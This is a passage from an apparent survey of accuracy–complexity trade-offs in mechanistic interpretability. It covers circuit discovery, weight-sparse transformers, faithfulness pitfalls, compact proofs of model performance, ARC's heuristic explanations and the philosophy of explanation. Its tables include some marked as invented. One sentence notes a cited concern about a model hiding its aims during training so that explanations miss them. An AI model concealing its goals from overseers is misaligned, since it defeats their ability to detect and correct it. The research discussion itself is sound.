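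Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such a statement is stable enough to file with a regulator. Analysts list every setting a competent person could defend, then calculate the share of combinations that give the most common statement. The statement is "filable" at a tolerance *α* if that share is at least 1 − *α*. He tried tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require shares of at least 95%, 90% and 80%, so a share of 41.1% fails all three. A simpler version with only two possible statements reached 72.9%, which also fails all three.

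Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, as noted earlier, because the settings determined how many edges each circuit had, and 60% of the circuits had either 10 or 10,000. But the figure of about 27% for circuits of the same size is an average that includes 2,692 circuits at the two largest sizes, which all gave the same statement:

| Edges | Circuits | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
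|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

At every size up to 2,000 edges, disagreement is between 34% and 58%. Excluding the two largest sizes raises the average from 27% to about 45%. Readers of a frontier would see that the claim about early layers comes mostly from very large circuits, but they still could not tell which layers matter in a circuit of 50 edges.

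The table also shows a loophole in the filing rule. A statement passes easily at 10,000 edges, where every combination agrees, but randomly chosen circuits agree just as well from 1,000 edges upward. Random circuits that large include parts of every component, so they can lead to only one statement. Analysts should therefore compare a statement's stability with that of random circuits of the same size. The rule also counts every combination equally, although some settings may be easier to defend. One metric accounts for 52% of the surviving combinations because it almost never rejected a circuit.

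The circuits often got different prompts right. Two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Mahale, the study's only author, has published a plan to repeat it on a second model, a 160-million-parameter Pythia, but had not done so when he wrote the paper in August 2026.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

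Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to improve the trade-off by changing the network instead of the search (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of units that could reach a chosen loss with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. Varying the target produced a curve of circuit size against loss. At any loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model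 with the same overall ability.

Some circuits were small enough to describe completely. The circuit for closing strings, for example, has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues plot a second curve to compare models, with each model's capability, measured by its loss on ordinary code, against the average size of its circuits. With the total number of parameters fixed, making more weights zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model less capable. Increasing the total number of parameters shifts the whole curve, so larger models can have smaller circuits at the same capability. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed while the model grows, the model becomes more capable and its circuits get smaller.

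The first curve helps a reader choose an explanation of an existing network, while the second helps a developer choose which network to build. The second is harder to act on because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce interpretable frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with a translation between their activations at each layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark recorded in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type.

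### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

Both curves measure a circuit's task performance, not its faithfulness. A researcher showed why this matters by replicating the study in February 2026 with small models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up, with sparse models having smaller circuits at the same loss on two of three tasks. Their advantage on the third was weaker and less consistent.

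The researcher then ran the search on a nonsense task. After "when", a name and an action, the circuit had to produce "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The normal version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed only about 10 units. Still, a search that can find a compact circuit for nonsense may be combining unrelated units into a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

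Comparing the circuits with the full networks revealed specific mismatches:

| What the researcher compared | In the circuit | In the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Where an attention head looks in the pronoun task | equally at every word | mainly at the name |
| How one unit responds to names | negative for female names | positive for male names |
| Whether another unit identifies questions | yes | no |
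| Right answers when both names have the same gender | often close to none | 81% |

The last row comes from a task with two names, where the pronoun should match the first. The search used only sentences whose two names had different genders, so a circuit could get them right by using the first name, or by using the second and predicting the opposite pronoun. Of 100 search runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits failed on same-gender sentences that the network usually got right.

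Part of the cause was a step that rescales activations before the output. Removing most of the network makes the activations smaller, so this step amplifies whatever remains. A few units with weak effects can then look sufficient. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its value in the full network, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Unlike the original, the replication set removed units to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. The researcher later thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, even though the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 units. Choosing the method with the better curve of size against task performance may therefore have made the explanations worse, and the researcher warned against treating that trade-off as the only goal.

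This criticism applies more to the search than to sparse training itself, and it covers a few circuits in small models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ablating with averages is an imperfect test, but one of their circuits passed a harder test by correctly predicting a mistake in the full network. The circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full network made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds evidence that does not rely on small circuits alone. It reports that many individual nonzero weights have understandable roles in sparse models but not in dense ones.

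### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Measuring faithfulness instead of task performance helps, but relying on the faithfulness score can also lead to a poor choice between circuits of the same size, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found in the comparison described earlier. The study judged the circuits mostly by how often each gave the same answer as the network, including when the network was wrong.

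The error rates given earlier apply when the test replaces excluded signals with signals from other prompts. In that case, following the score lost an average of one or two percentage points of agreement, so most errors were between circuits of similar quality. Other replacements gave worse results. For circuits from attribution patching with integrated gradients, the error rate rose from 24.4% to 46.2% when the test used average signals.

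A weak discovery method cannot explain all of this. The researchers also swapped some components of published circuits for others from outside, keeping the size fixed. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, the worse of two altered circuits got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the score used signals from other prompts and in 53.4% when it used zeros. In the pairs misranked using zeros, the better-scoring circuit agreed with correct completions 25.5 percentage points less often than the other.

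The proposed cause is that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components. A circuit may score well because it works with the replacement signals, even if it describes the network less well under normal conditions. To test this, the researchers took 100 pairs of circuits that the score consistently ranked wrongly and restored some of the network's original signals outside the circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

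The researchers made up to 50 attempts per pair to find these repairs, although each repair also had to work on new prompts. The measure of quality also depends on ablation, since they had to replace the excluded signals to run the circuits. Still, the results suggest that the problem will often be worst at the simple end of a frontier, where the test replaces the most signals.

### What a circuit frontier must disclose

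A report of a frontier needs to state the graph, unit of size, ablation, source of replacement signals, rule for ranking edges and order of averaging, since changing any of these can move the points. It also needs to describe the prompts, because a high score can hide two mechanisms in one circuit. Rai and colleagues ran an ordinary search on a mixture of arithmetic questions and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the arithmetic questions and 0.70 on the box questions, although circuits found for each task alone failed on the other.

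The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared circuits from different versions of a task, such as sentences with two or three people. They found only 43 of 136 pairs in which each circuit worked about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit. A frontier should show accuracy separately for each version, because a single average might not distinguish a circuit that works everywhere from one that works on half the prompts.

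Researchers should also report how much each circuit changes when they repeat the search. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a search on many random subsets of the prompts and keep only the components that appear almost every time. They prove that these components would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of prompts. On language tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than circuits from the ordinary procedure, with equal or better accuracy, so some of the ordinary circuits are not on the frontier.

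Stability needs its own column because it does not imply accuracy. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two methods at a range of sizes and finds that one gives more consistent circuits without being consistently more faithful. A method could score perfectly on consistency by returning the same circuit for every task. Comparing circuits with random ones of the same size guards against this. Makou and colleagues used 100 random circuits for each circuit they tested.

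In an invented report on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the researchers ranked edges by magnitude, replaced the signals along excluded edges with signals from prompts that used other names, repeated the search ten times and stopped at 200 edges.

| Edges | Average faithfulness | Range for the middle half of prompts | Same answer as the network | Same answer, sentences with three names | Edges shared by two runs |
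|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.95 | 71% | 52% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 88% | 61% | 35% |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.80 to 1.10 | 95% | 90% | 40% |

The 50-edge circuit looks like a reasonable compromise for a reader who cares only about average faithfulness. It matches the network on only 61% of sentences with three names, so a reader who cares about those sentences needs the 200-edge circuit. A reader who wants to know which particular edges matter should be cautious with both circuits, since two runs of the search share fewer than half of their edges.

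## Proofs of different lengths

A circuit's score depends on the prompts researchers sample and on what they substitute for the parts they remove. A proof can instead cover every input in a stated domain, using worst-case bounds for whatever the explanation leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of a network into proofs that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. They measured complexity by the compute needed to check the proof, and accuracy by how close the guaranteed share comes to the true one.

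Each proof has two parts. A program *C* reads the network's weights and computes a number *b*. A mathematical argument then shows that, for any network of the same design, *C* never returns more than the true performance:

*C*(weights) = *b* ≤ *s*

Here *s* is the network's average score on the task over all inputs. The researchers write the argument once, and applying it to a particular network means running *C*. They estimate a proof's length from the number of arithmetic operations in that run, and its tightness from *b*/*s*. Tightness is relative to the network's own score, so a poor network can have a very tight proof. For example, if a network is right 60% of the time, a proof that guarantees 60% is as tight as possible.

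### The Max-of-K network

Gross and colleagues used a small transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained to output the largest of *K* whole numbers from 0 to 63. With *K* = 4, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. The team trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all lists.

The networks work in much the same way. An attention circuit sets how much weight each number in the list gets, and an output circuit turns the weighted numbers into scores for the possible answers. A third path carries the last number straight to the output and has little effect.

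The attention circuit gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller, almost regardless of their order or of which number comes last. The weight therefore splits about 77% to 23% between 41 and 40, and about 98% to 2% between 41 and 38. The output circuit copies whichever number gets the weight. Copying is unreliable for the seven smallest numbers, but only about one list in 7,000 contains nothing larger.

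### From the trivial proof to brute force

The trivial proof shows only that the network is right at least 0% of the time, and it takes no work. The brute-force proof consists of running the network on every list. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

The cubic proof is named for the computation it requires, which grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It relies on attention producing a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can do no more harm than copies of the worst one. For the list 10, 25, 40, 7, suppose the network answers 40 on every list that ends in 7 and fills the other places with 40 and copies of at most one other number from the original list. It must then also answer 40 on the original list. The program therefore only has to check combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other, using the least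 favourable order for each.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every such combination. For each largest number, the program puts all the numbers well below it in one group. It then assumes the number in the group that gets the most attention also pushes hardest towards a wrong answer, although these may be two different numbers. If a list contains another number too close to the largest, the program counts the list as wrong. In the network the team studied most closely, this rule applied to about 6.9% of lists.

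Some sub-cubic proofs also simplify the attention circuit to a single direction that runs from small numbers to large ones, and add a limit on the error this causes. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the operations rounded to a power of two:

| Proof | What it uses about the attention circuit | What it uses about the output circuit | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
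| Trivial | nothing | nothing | none | 0% |
| Sub-cubic | weight rises with size and hardly depends on the last number | one worst case covers all much smaller numbers | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, single direction | one direction, plus a careful error limit | same | 4.2 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, single direction | one direction, plus a cheap error limit | same | 2.1 million | 31.6% |
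| Cubic | order hardly matters | a mixture is no worse than its worst member | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Brute force | nothing | nothing | 141 trillion | 99.92% |

The cubic proof takes about a four-millionth of the work of brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is only 4.6 percentage points lower. Reducing the work by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

On these averages, the ordinary sub-cubic proof dominates the one with a single direction and a careful error limit, even though the latter uses more detailed knowledge of the attention circuit. That knowledge reduces the computation needed to check the attention part in larger networks. But the output part still takes just as much computation, because the team found no short account of how the circuit copies numbers, so the total hardly falls.

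The advantage over brute force grows quickly as the lists get longer. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### Understanding, length and tightness

The team ran 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The variants come from combining ten ways to limit the attention error, five ways to handle the direct path and two ways to add up the parts. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees.

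To measure how much understanding a proof uses, Gross and colleagues counted the free parameters it leaves unexplained, which have to be filled in by checking the network. This number, which they call the unexplained dimensionality, is about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the sub-cubic proofs. Shorter proofs therefore tend to use more understanding.

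So across all the strategies, more understanding is associated with worse bounds. Within one type of proof, the relation is reversed. Among proofs that reduce attention to a single direction, bounds were tighter for networks whose attention circuit was close to one direction. In the group with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound, so the evidence is only suggestive.

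Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Here it arises because researchers use extra understanding to shorten the proof, and a shorter proof loses detail. A weak bound from a short proof therefore doesn't show that the explanation is worse than one used in a longer proof. Readers can compare explanations fairly, using proofs of similar length, only if researchers publish the frontier.

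### Why a wrong explanation cannot give a false bound

The argument behind each proof holds for every network of the same design, even if the explanation doesn't fit. If order mattered a lot in some network, assuming the worst order would lower the bound but not make it false. With interchange intervention accuracy, by contrast, a wrong explanation can get a perfect score if the alignment map is flexible enough.

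Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this property to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Their method has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
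2. For each pair, find the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can reduce that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

If the right answer leads by 5 points and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by 6, the pair doesn't count towards the bound.

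An earlier explanation held that each neuron responds identically to all the rearrangements in certain groups. It gave a lower bound of 0% on the accuracy of every network. Wu and colleagues' own explanation gave an average bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds to check, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The team found that 45% of the networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. The average bound for the remaining 55% was 91.7%.

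A weak bound is still poor evidence that an explanation is false. The earlier explanation describes real properties of the neurons but leaves too much unspecified to support a guarantee. Researchers must also translate an informal explanation into a program, and may make needlessly pessimistic choices when they do.

An explanation can pass causal interventions even when it is wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier study's interventions on a network that the earlier explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. A tight bound from a short proof therefore supports an explanation more strongly than passing those interventions does, though failing an intervention is stronger evidence against an explanation than failing to find such a bound. A frontier report could include both the bound and the intervention results.

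Researchers still need other methods to find the explanation, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) classifies compact proofs as an evaluation method that rewards both accuracy and simplicity. A proof's guarantee covers only the property and inputs in its theorem. In the Max-of-K study, the guarantee also depends on treating the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact, a gap that Gross and colleagues left to future work.

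### Small errors that compound

Gross and colleagues identify compounding errors as the main obstacle to short proofs. The attention circuit in Max-of-K is the product of four matrices. After they separated out the main directions in each matrix, the remainder looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise is too small to change which number gets the most attention.

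Proving this directly means multiplying out all four matrices, which is the work a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. The team tried several cheaper limits:

| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some of the matrices, then add up the worst cases | 5.67 |
| Find how far each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply the four figures | 43 |
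| Add up the worst cases without multiplying any matrices | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The last limit is several times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so a proof that relied on it would guarantee nothing. The limits are this large because they allow for the errors in the four matrices combining in the most harmful way. The errors don't combine this way in the real network, but Gross and colleagues have no short argument showing why, and they suspect that in many cases none exists.

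Later researchers extended the method to other parts of a transformer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. These networks have a layer of 512 neurons, which earlier work had described only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. They could then use standard mathematics to put an upper bound on the layer's error without checking all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

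The step to a language model has been much harder. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries it on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers. The paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, so researchers would no longer have to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. The error limit grows from layer to layer:

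error after this layer ≤ *M* × error after the previous layer + new error

*M* is the most that a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If *M* is 3 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the limit on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 4.0 after four and about 2,950 after ten.

The resulting bounds were informative only within a single layer of neurons and guaranteed nothing about the full story-writing model. Part of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers added a training penalty for this overlap. The penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80% and increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by only about 20%. But at that setting, the crosscoder preserved only about half as much of the model's performance in the layer they examined. The penalty had similar effects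 in Pythia models of very different sizes, but the researchers did not obtain a useful guarantee for any complete language model.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the Max-of-K study, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between a network's parts, and that proving a pattern is absent is generally hard.

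The center's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives 1/10 as a best guess. Evidence of a pattern would change the guess. The center applied this approach to Max-of-K, roughly following the cubic proof but estimating the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The estimates came much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

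This approach lacks the main safeguard of a proof, because a heuristic estimate can be too optimistic if the network contains a harmful pattern that nobody has noticed. A frontier report should therefore never plot estimates and proven bounds as if they were the same kind of accuracy.

The center scores heuristic explanations by surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour

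The first term counts, in bits, the coincidences noted in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation. The sum resembles the two-part code but measures something different. The center's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. The rule "always true" describes those outputs in very few bits but doesn't explain why this circuit follows the rule.

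The circuit has two halves that read the same inputs and feed a final OR gate. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be true or false, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit. An OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

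At the inputs, one half has a NOT gate wherever the other doesn't, and in later layers their NOT gates match. The halves therefore tend to disagree, which raises the chance of a "true" output to 78.1%. Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. By De Morgan's laws, one half is then the exact negation of the other, so the output is always true.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
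|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of all the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

All four explanations are on the frontier, since each one is longer than the last and leaves less surprise. The third lowers the total by only 0.08 bits, and it would not be the best choice under any fixed weighting of the two columns. But it supplies 16 of the 23 bits in the complete explanation. Someone looking only for large drops in the total might have abandoned the approach that led to the answer.

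### Competing with random sampling

The center's later work focuses on estimating rare failures. Developers normally estimate how often a network fails by running it on random inputs, but a sample may contain no examples of a very rare failure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for any network design, some method can estimate average behaviour from the weights at least as efficiently as sampling does, averaged over random networks of that design. The method must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

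Wu, Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated such a method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their main test networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights. Their program starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of activations for each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network. The simplest version tracks little more than averages. More detailed versions also track how groups of neurons vary together, which takes more computing but reduces the error, so the method has its own accuracy–complexity frontier.

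At computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, the best versions were more accurate than sampling, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the events became rarer. However, the networks had random weights, and the method becomes less efficient as networks get deeper.

These estimates don't account for the structure a network acquires in training. The center hopes to record this structure as it forms and supply it to the estimator as advice. The researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, according to the same overview. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related difficulty about a model that hides its aims during training. Those aims may have no effect on its training performance, so an explanation built to account for performance could leave them out. A researcher at the center replied in 2026 that it now has much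 clearer answers to most such questions.

Even if this programme succeeds, its explanations may not help human readers. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand, because its purpose is to give an algorithm what it needs to make an estimate. The amount of computation would then be a better measure of complexity than length, and a frontier of these explanations would mainly show how much computation a more accurate estimate requires.

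## Arguments for reporting one explanation

The case for frontier reporting depends on two claims, that no single trade-off between accuracy and complexity suits every use and that reporting only one explanation hides the researchers' choice of trade-off. Many researchers would dispute at least one of these claims, and they have better reasons than habit for presenting a single explanation.

### Realism

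Because a network performs a definite series of calculations, a realist concludes that there is a fact about how it produces a behaviour, and that the researcher's task is to find it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop this into their "explanatory view", which holds that a network that performs well on new inputs already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations on the concepts it has learned. They call the idealised form of this explanation the ur-explanation.

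An explanation of a network is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer, for a stated range of inputs. Behavioural faithfulness requires only matching outputs. Suppose a network computes 2 + 5 + 1 by first getting 7 and then 8. An explanation in which the network adds 5 and 1 first also gives 8, but its intermediate value is 6, so it is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

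Ayonrinde and Jaburi support their view with the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in unseen things such as electrons. If a theory were far from the truth, its success in predicting new observations would be a miracle. They apply the argument twice:

1. Networks predict new data very well. This would be an extraordinary coincidence unless their internal representations roughly matched real features of the world, so there is an explanation inside them to find.
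2. If a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, that too would be a coincidence unless it roughly matched the explanation inside.

They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique. If so, conflicting explanations can't all be right. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, describes two teams that analysed the same network and proposed contradictory mechanisms. A realist wants to know which team is right, and a plot from which readers choose a mechanism by taste would not show that.

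But the argument supports approximate truth, and two different explanations can both be approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assert uniqueness without arguing for it separately. Their definition doesn't single out a readable explanation either. A full record of the network's calculations matches every layer exactly, but they agree that its length makes it a poor explanation. Anything shorter leaves something out. Although they are realists, they accept that how much it may leave out depends on the reader, so no single exchange rate between accuracy and complexity suits everyone. Someone who wants to steer a model crudely needs less detail than someone who wants a guarantee. They also endorse researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at some chosen scale of precision, and they add that the measure of precision is also a choice.

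A single mechanism can have many acceptable explanations. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines one such set as every explanation that is within a fixed distance of the true one and also helps a model predict nearly as well as possible. This definition requires a known true explanation, which researchers studying a trained network don't have.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the "real" one. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can yield a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on its settings. Williams and colleagues suggest that this variation is a problem only for researchers who expect a single correct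 list of features.

Their reply works for explanations at different levels of detail, but not for explanations that contradict each other at the same level. Realism is therefore a good reason to treat a tie between contradictory explanations as unresolved. It also supports scoring intermediate values, since a false explanation can dominate a true one when the test covers only outputs. It is a weaker reason to publish a single circuit. Makou and colleagues warn that finding one circuit does not uniquely identify the mechanism, even though their own results fit a single mechanism fairly well.

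### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim should be one that evidence could refute. A researcher who commits to a 50-edge circuit takes that risk, because the circuit may fail on new sentences. Publishing circuits of 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 edges reduces the risk, because the researcher can respond to the same failure by saying that the 200-edge circuit was always the better account.

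The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation should be hard to vary. *Evaluating Explanations* adapts his example of the Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. The myth implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false, but a believer could also swap in other gods and motives without changing any prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains why the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and nobody can change its details so freely. In the paper's formal version, an explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases this quantity:

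*hv*(*E*) = log *P*(data according to *E*) − complexity of *E*

In bits, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. It gives a fairly principled way to pick one circuit. When circuits are built by adding edges one at a time from a ranked list, a circuit is hard to vary only if adding the next edge or removing the last one would not improve *hv*. If each edge adds less accuracy than the one before, only one circuit meets this condition, apart from ties. But that circuit is best only for a reader who values a bit of accuracy and a bit of simplicity equally.

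A vague claim is untestable even if it is the only explanation reported. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites Leavitt and Morcos's criticism that attention heatmaps and similar pictures give people intuition but no claims that could be refuted. The paper considers causal and mechanistic work better, but finds that many current interpretations still fall short.

Fixing the tests in advance helps more. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses numerical thresholds chosen before the analysis, so nobody can quietly weaken a claim that misses its threshold. The paper credits these thresholds with three of its most useful results. One is that attribution patching scores ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training. Researchers could do the same for every point on a frontier, as in this invented example:

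| Edges | Original score | Prediction for new sentences | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | at least 0.50 | 0.52 | passes |
| 50 | 0.80 | at least 0.75 | 0.61 | fails |
| 200 | 0.93 | at least 0.88 | 0.90 | passes |

A 200-edge circuit's success does not change the failure of a 50-edge circuit. Researchers must report every result, because the more explanations they test, the more likely one is to pass by luck. If four wrong explanations each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%.

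Reporting a single explanation can also hide the ones that failed. If a researcher tries several cut-offs and publishes only the circuit that did best, readers never see the switch from one explanation to another in the same family. Researchers are easier to hold to account when they report a frontier and fix its predictions in advance.

### Virtues that two axes omit

Some of the best scientific explanations are valued for more than accuracy and simplicity. Einstein's general relativity predicted how much the sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington confirmed this during the eclipse of 1919. The theory of electromagnetism showed that electricity and magnetism, which had seemed separate, are aspects of one force. If merits like prediction and unification matter most, experts could weigh all the merits and report the best explanation overall, which an accuracy–complexity frontier might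 not include.

*Evaluating Explanations* collects these merits in its Explanatory Virtues Framework, which draws on four perspectives from the philosophy of science:

| Perspective | What makes an explanation good |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | It was plausible beforehand, fits the data, makes narrow predictions and connects separate observations |
| Kuhnian, after Thomas Kuhn | It is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and successful with new phenomena |
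| Deutschian | It is testable and hard to vary |
| Nomological | It appeals to general laws |

The framework gives formulas for several of these virtues. Co-explanation, for example, measures how well an explanation accounts for observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each alone:

co-explanation = log₂ [*P*(all observations) / product of *P*(each observation)]

Suppose researchers switch off each attention head in a model independently with probability 1/2, and two behaviours both fail. If each behaviour depends on its own head, the chance of both failing is 1/4, and co-explanation is zero. If both depend on one shared head, the chance is 1/2, and co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25), or one bit. Separate frontiers for the two behaviours would not show the shared-head explanation's advantage. There is evidence that real networks share parts in this way, since induction heads, which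 continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, seem to serve many tasks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use the framework to judge current methods:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering inputs or activations | testable, with adjustable simplicity | gives no causal account and may be vulnerable to outliers |
| Sparse autoencoders | accuracy, simplicity and tests on new data | researchers can add features without clear justification |
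| Circuits | testable predictions about interventions | researchers study circuits one at a time and have few general laws about them |
| Compact proofs | reward both accuracy and simplicity, and usually need a causal explanation | nobody knows how to get informative results for much larger models |

These verdicts are the two researchers' own ratings on a three-level scale. Both had worked on methods they rate, Jaburi on compact proofs and Ayonrinde on choosing autoencoders by description length. They consider simplicity, success with new phenomena and being hard to vary the most important virtues, but they give no formula for combining them. A high score on one virtue can also mislead. For example, conspiracy theories connect a remarkable number of facts, but only by being very complex.

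A frontier that plots accuracy within one model against complexity doesn't show whether an explanation carries over to other models. Suppose one 50-edge circuit has an accuracy of 0.82 but appears in only one model, while another of the same size has an accuracy of 0.80 and recurs in five other models. A strict frontier drops the second, although many researchers would find it more valuable. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several ways that claims about mechanisms could carry over between models, and criteria for predicting which mechanisms will.

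A frontier with an axis for every virtue would be almost useless. If 100 explanations have random, independent scores, on average about 5 are undominated with two axes, 14 with three, 28 with four and 44 with five. Real virtues are not independent, so the numbers would differ, but a frontier with a dozen axes would probably exclude very little. Using a few axes, keeping the near-ties and listing the other virtues in extra columns is better.

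*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes a similar argument about prediction models. Models with almost the same error can differ in simplicity, fairness and the variables they rely on, so the paper recommends showing users the whole set. It also points out that a trade-off between two goals may not exist in practice. Sometimes a very simple model is nearly as accurate as the best one, in which case reporting one explanation loses little.

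### How people use explanations

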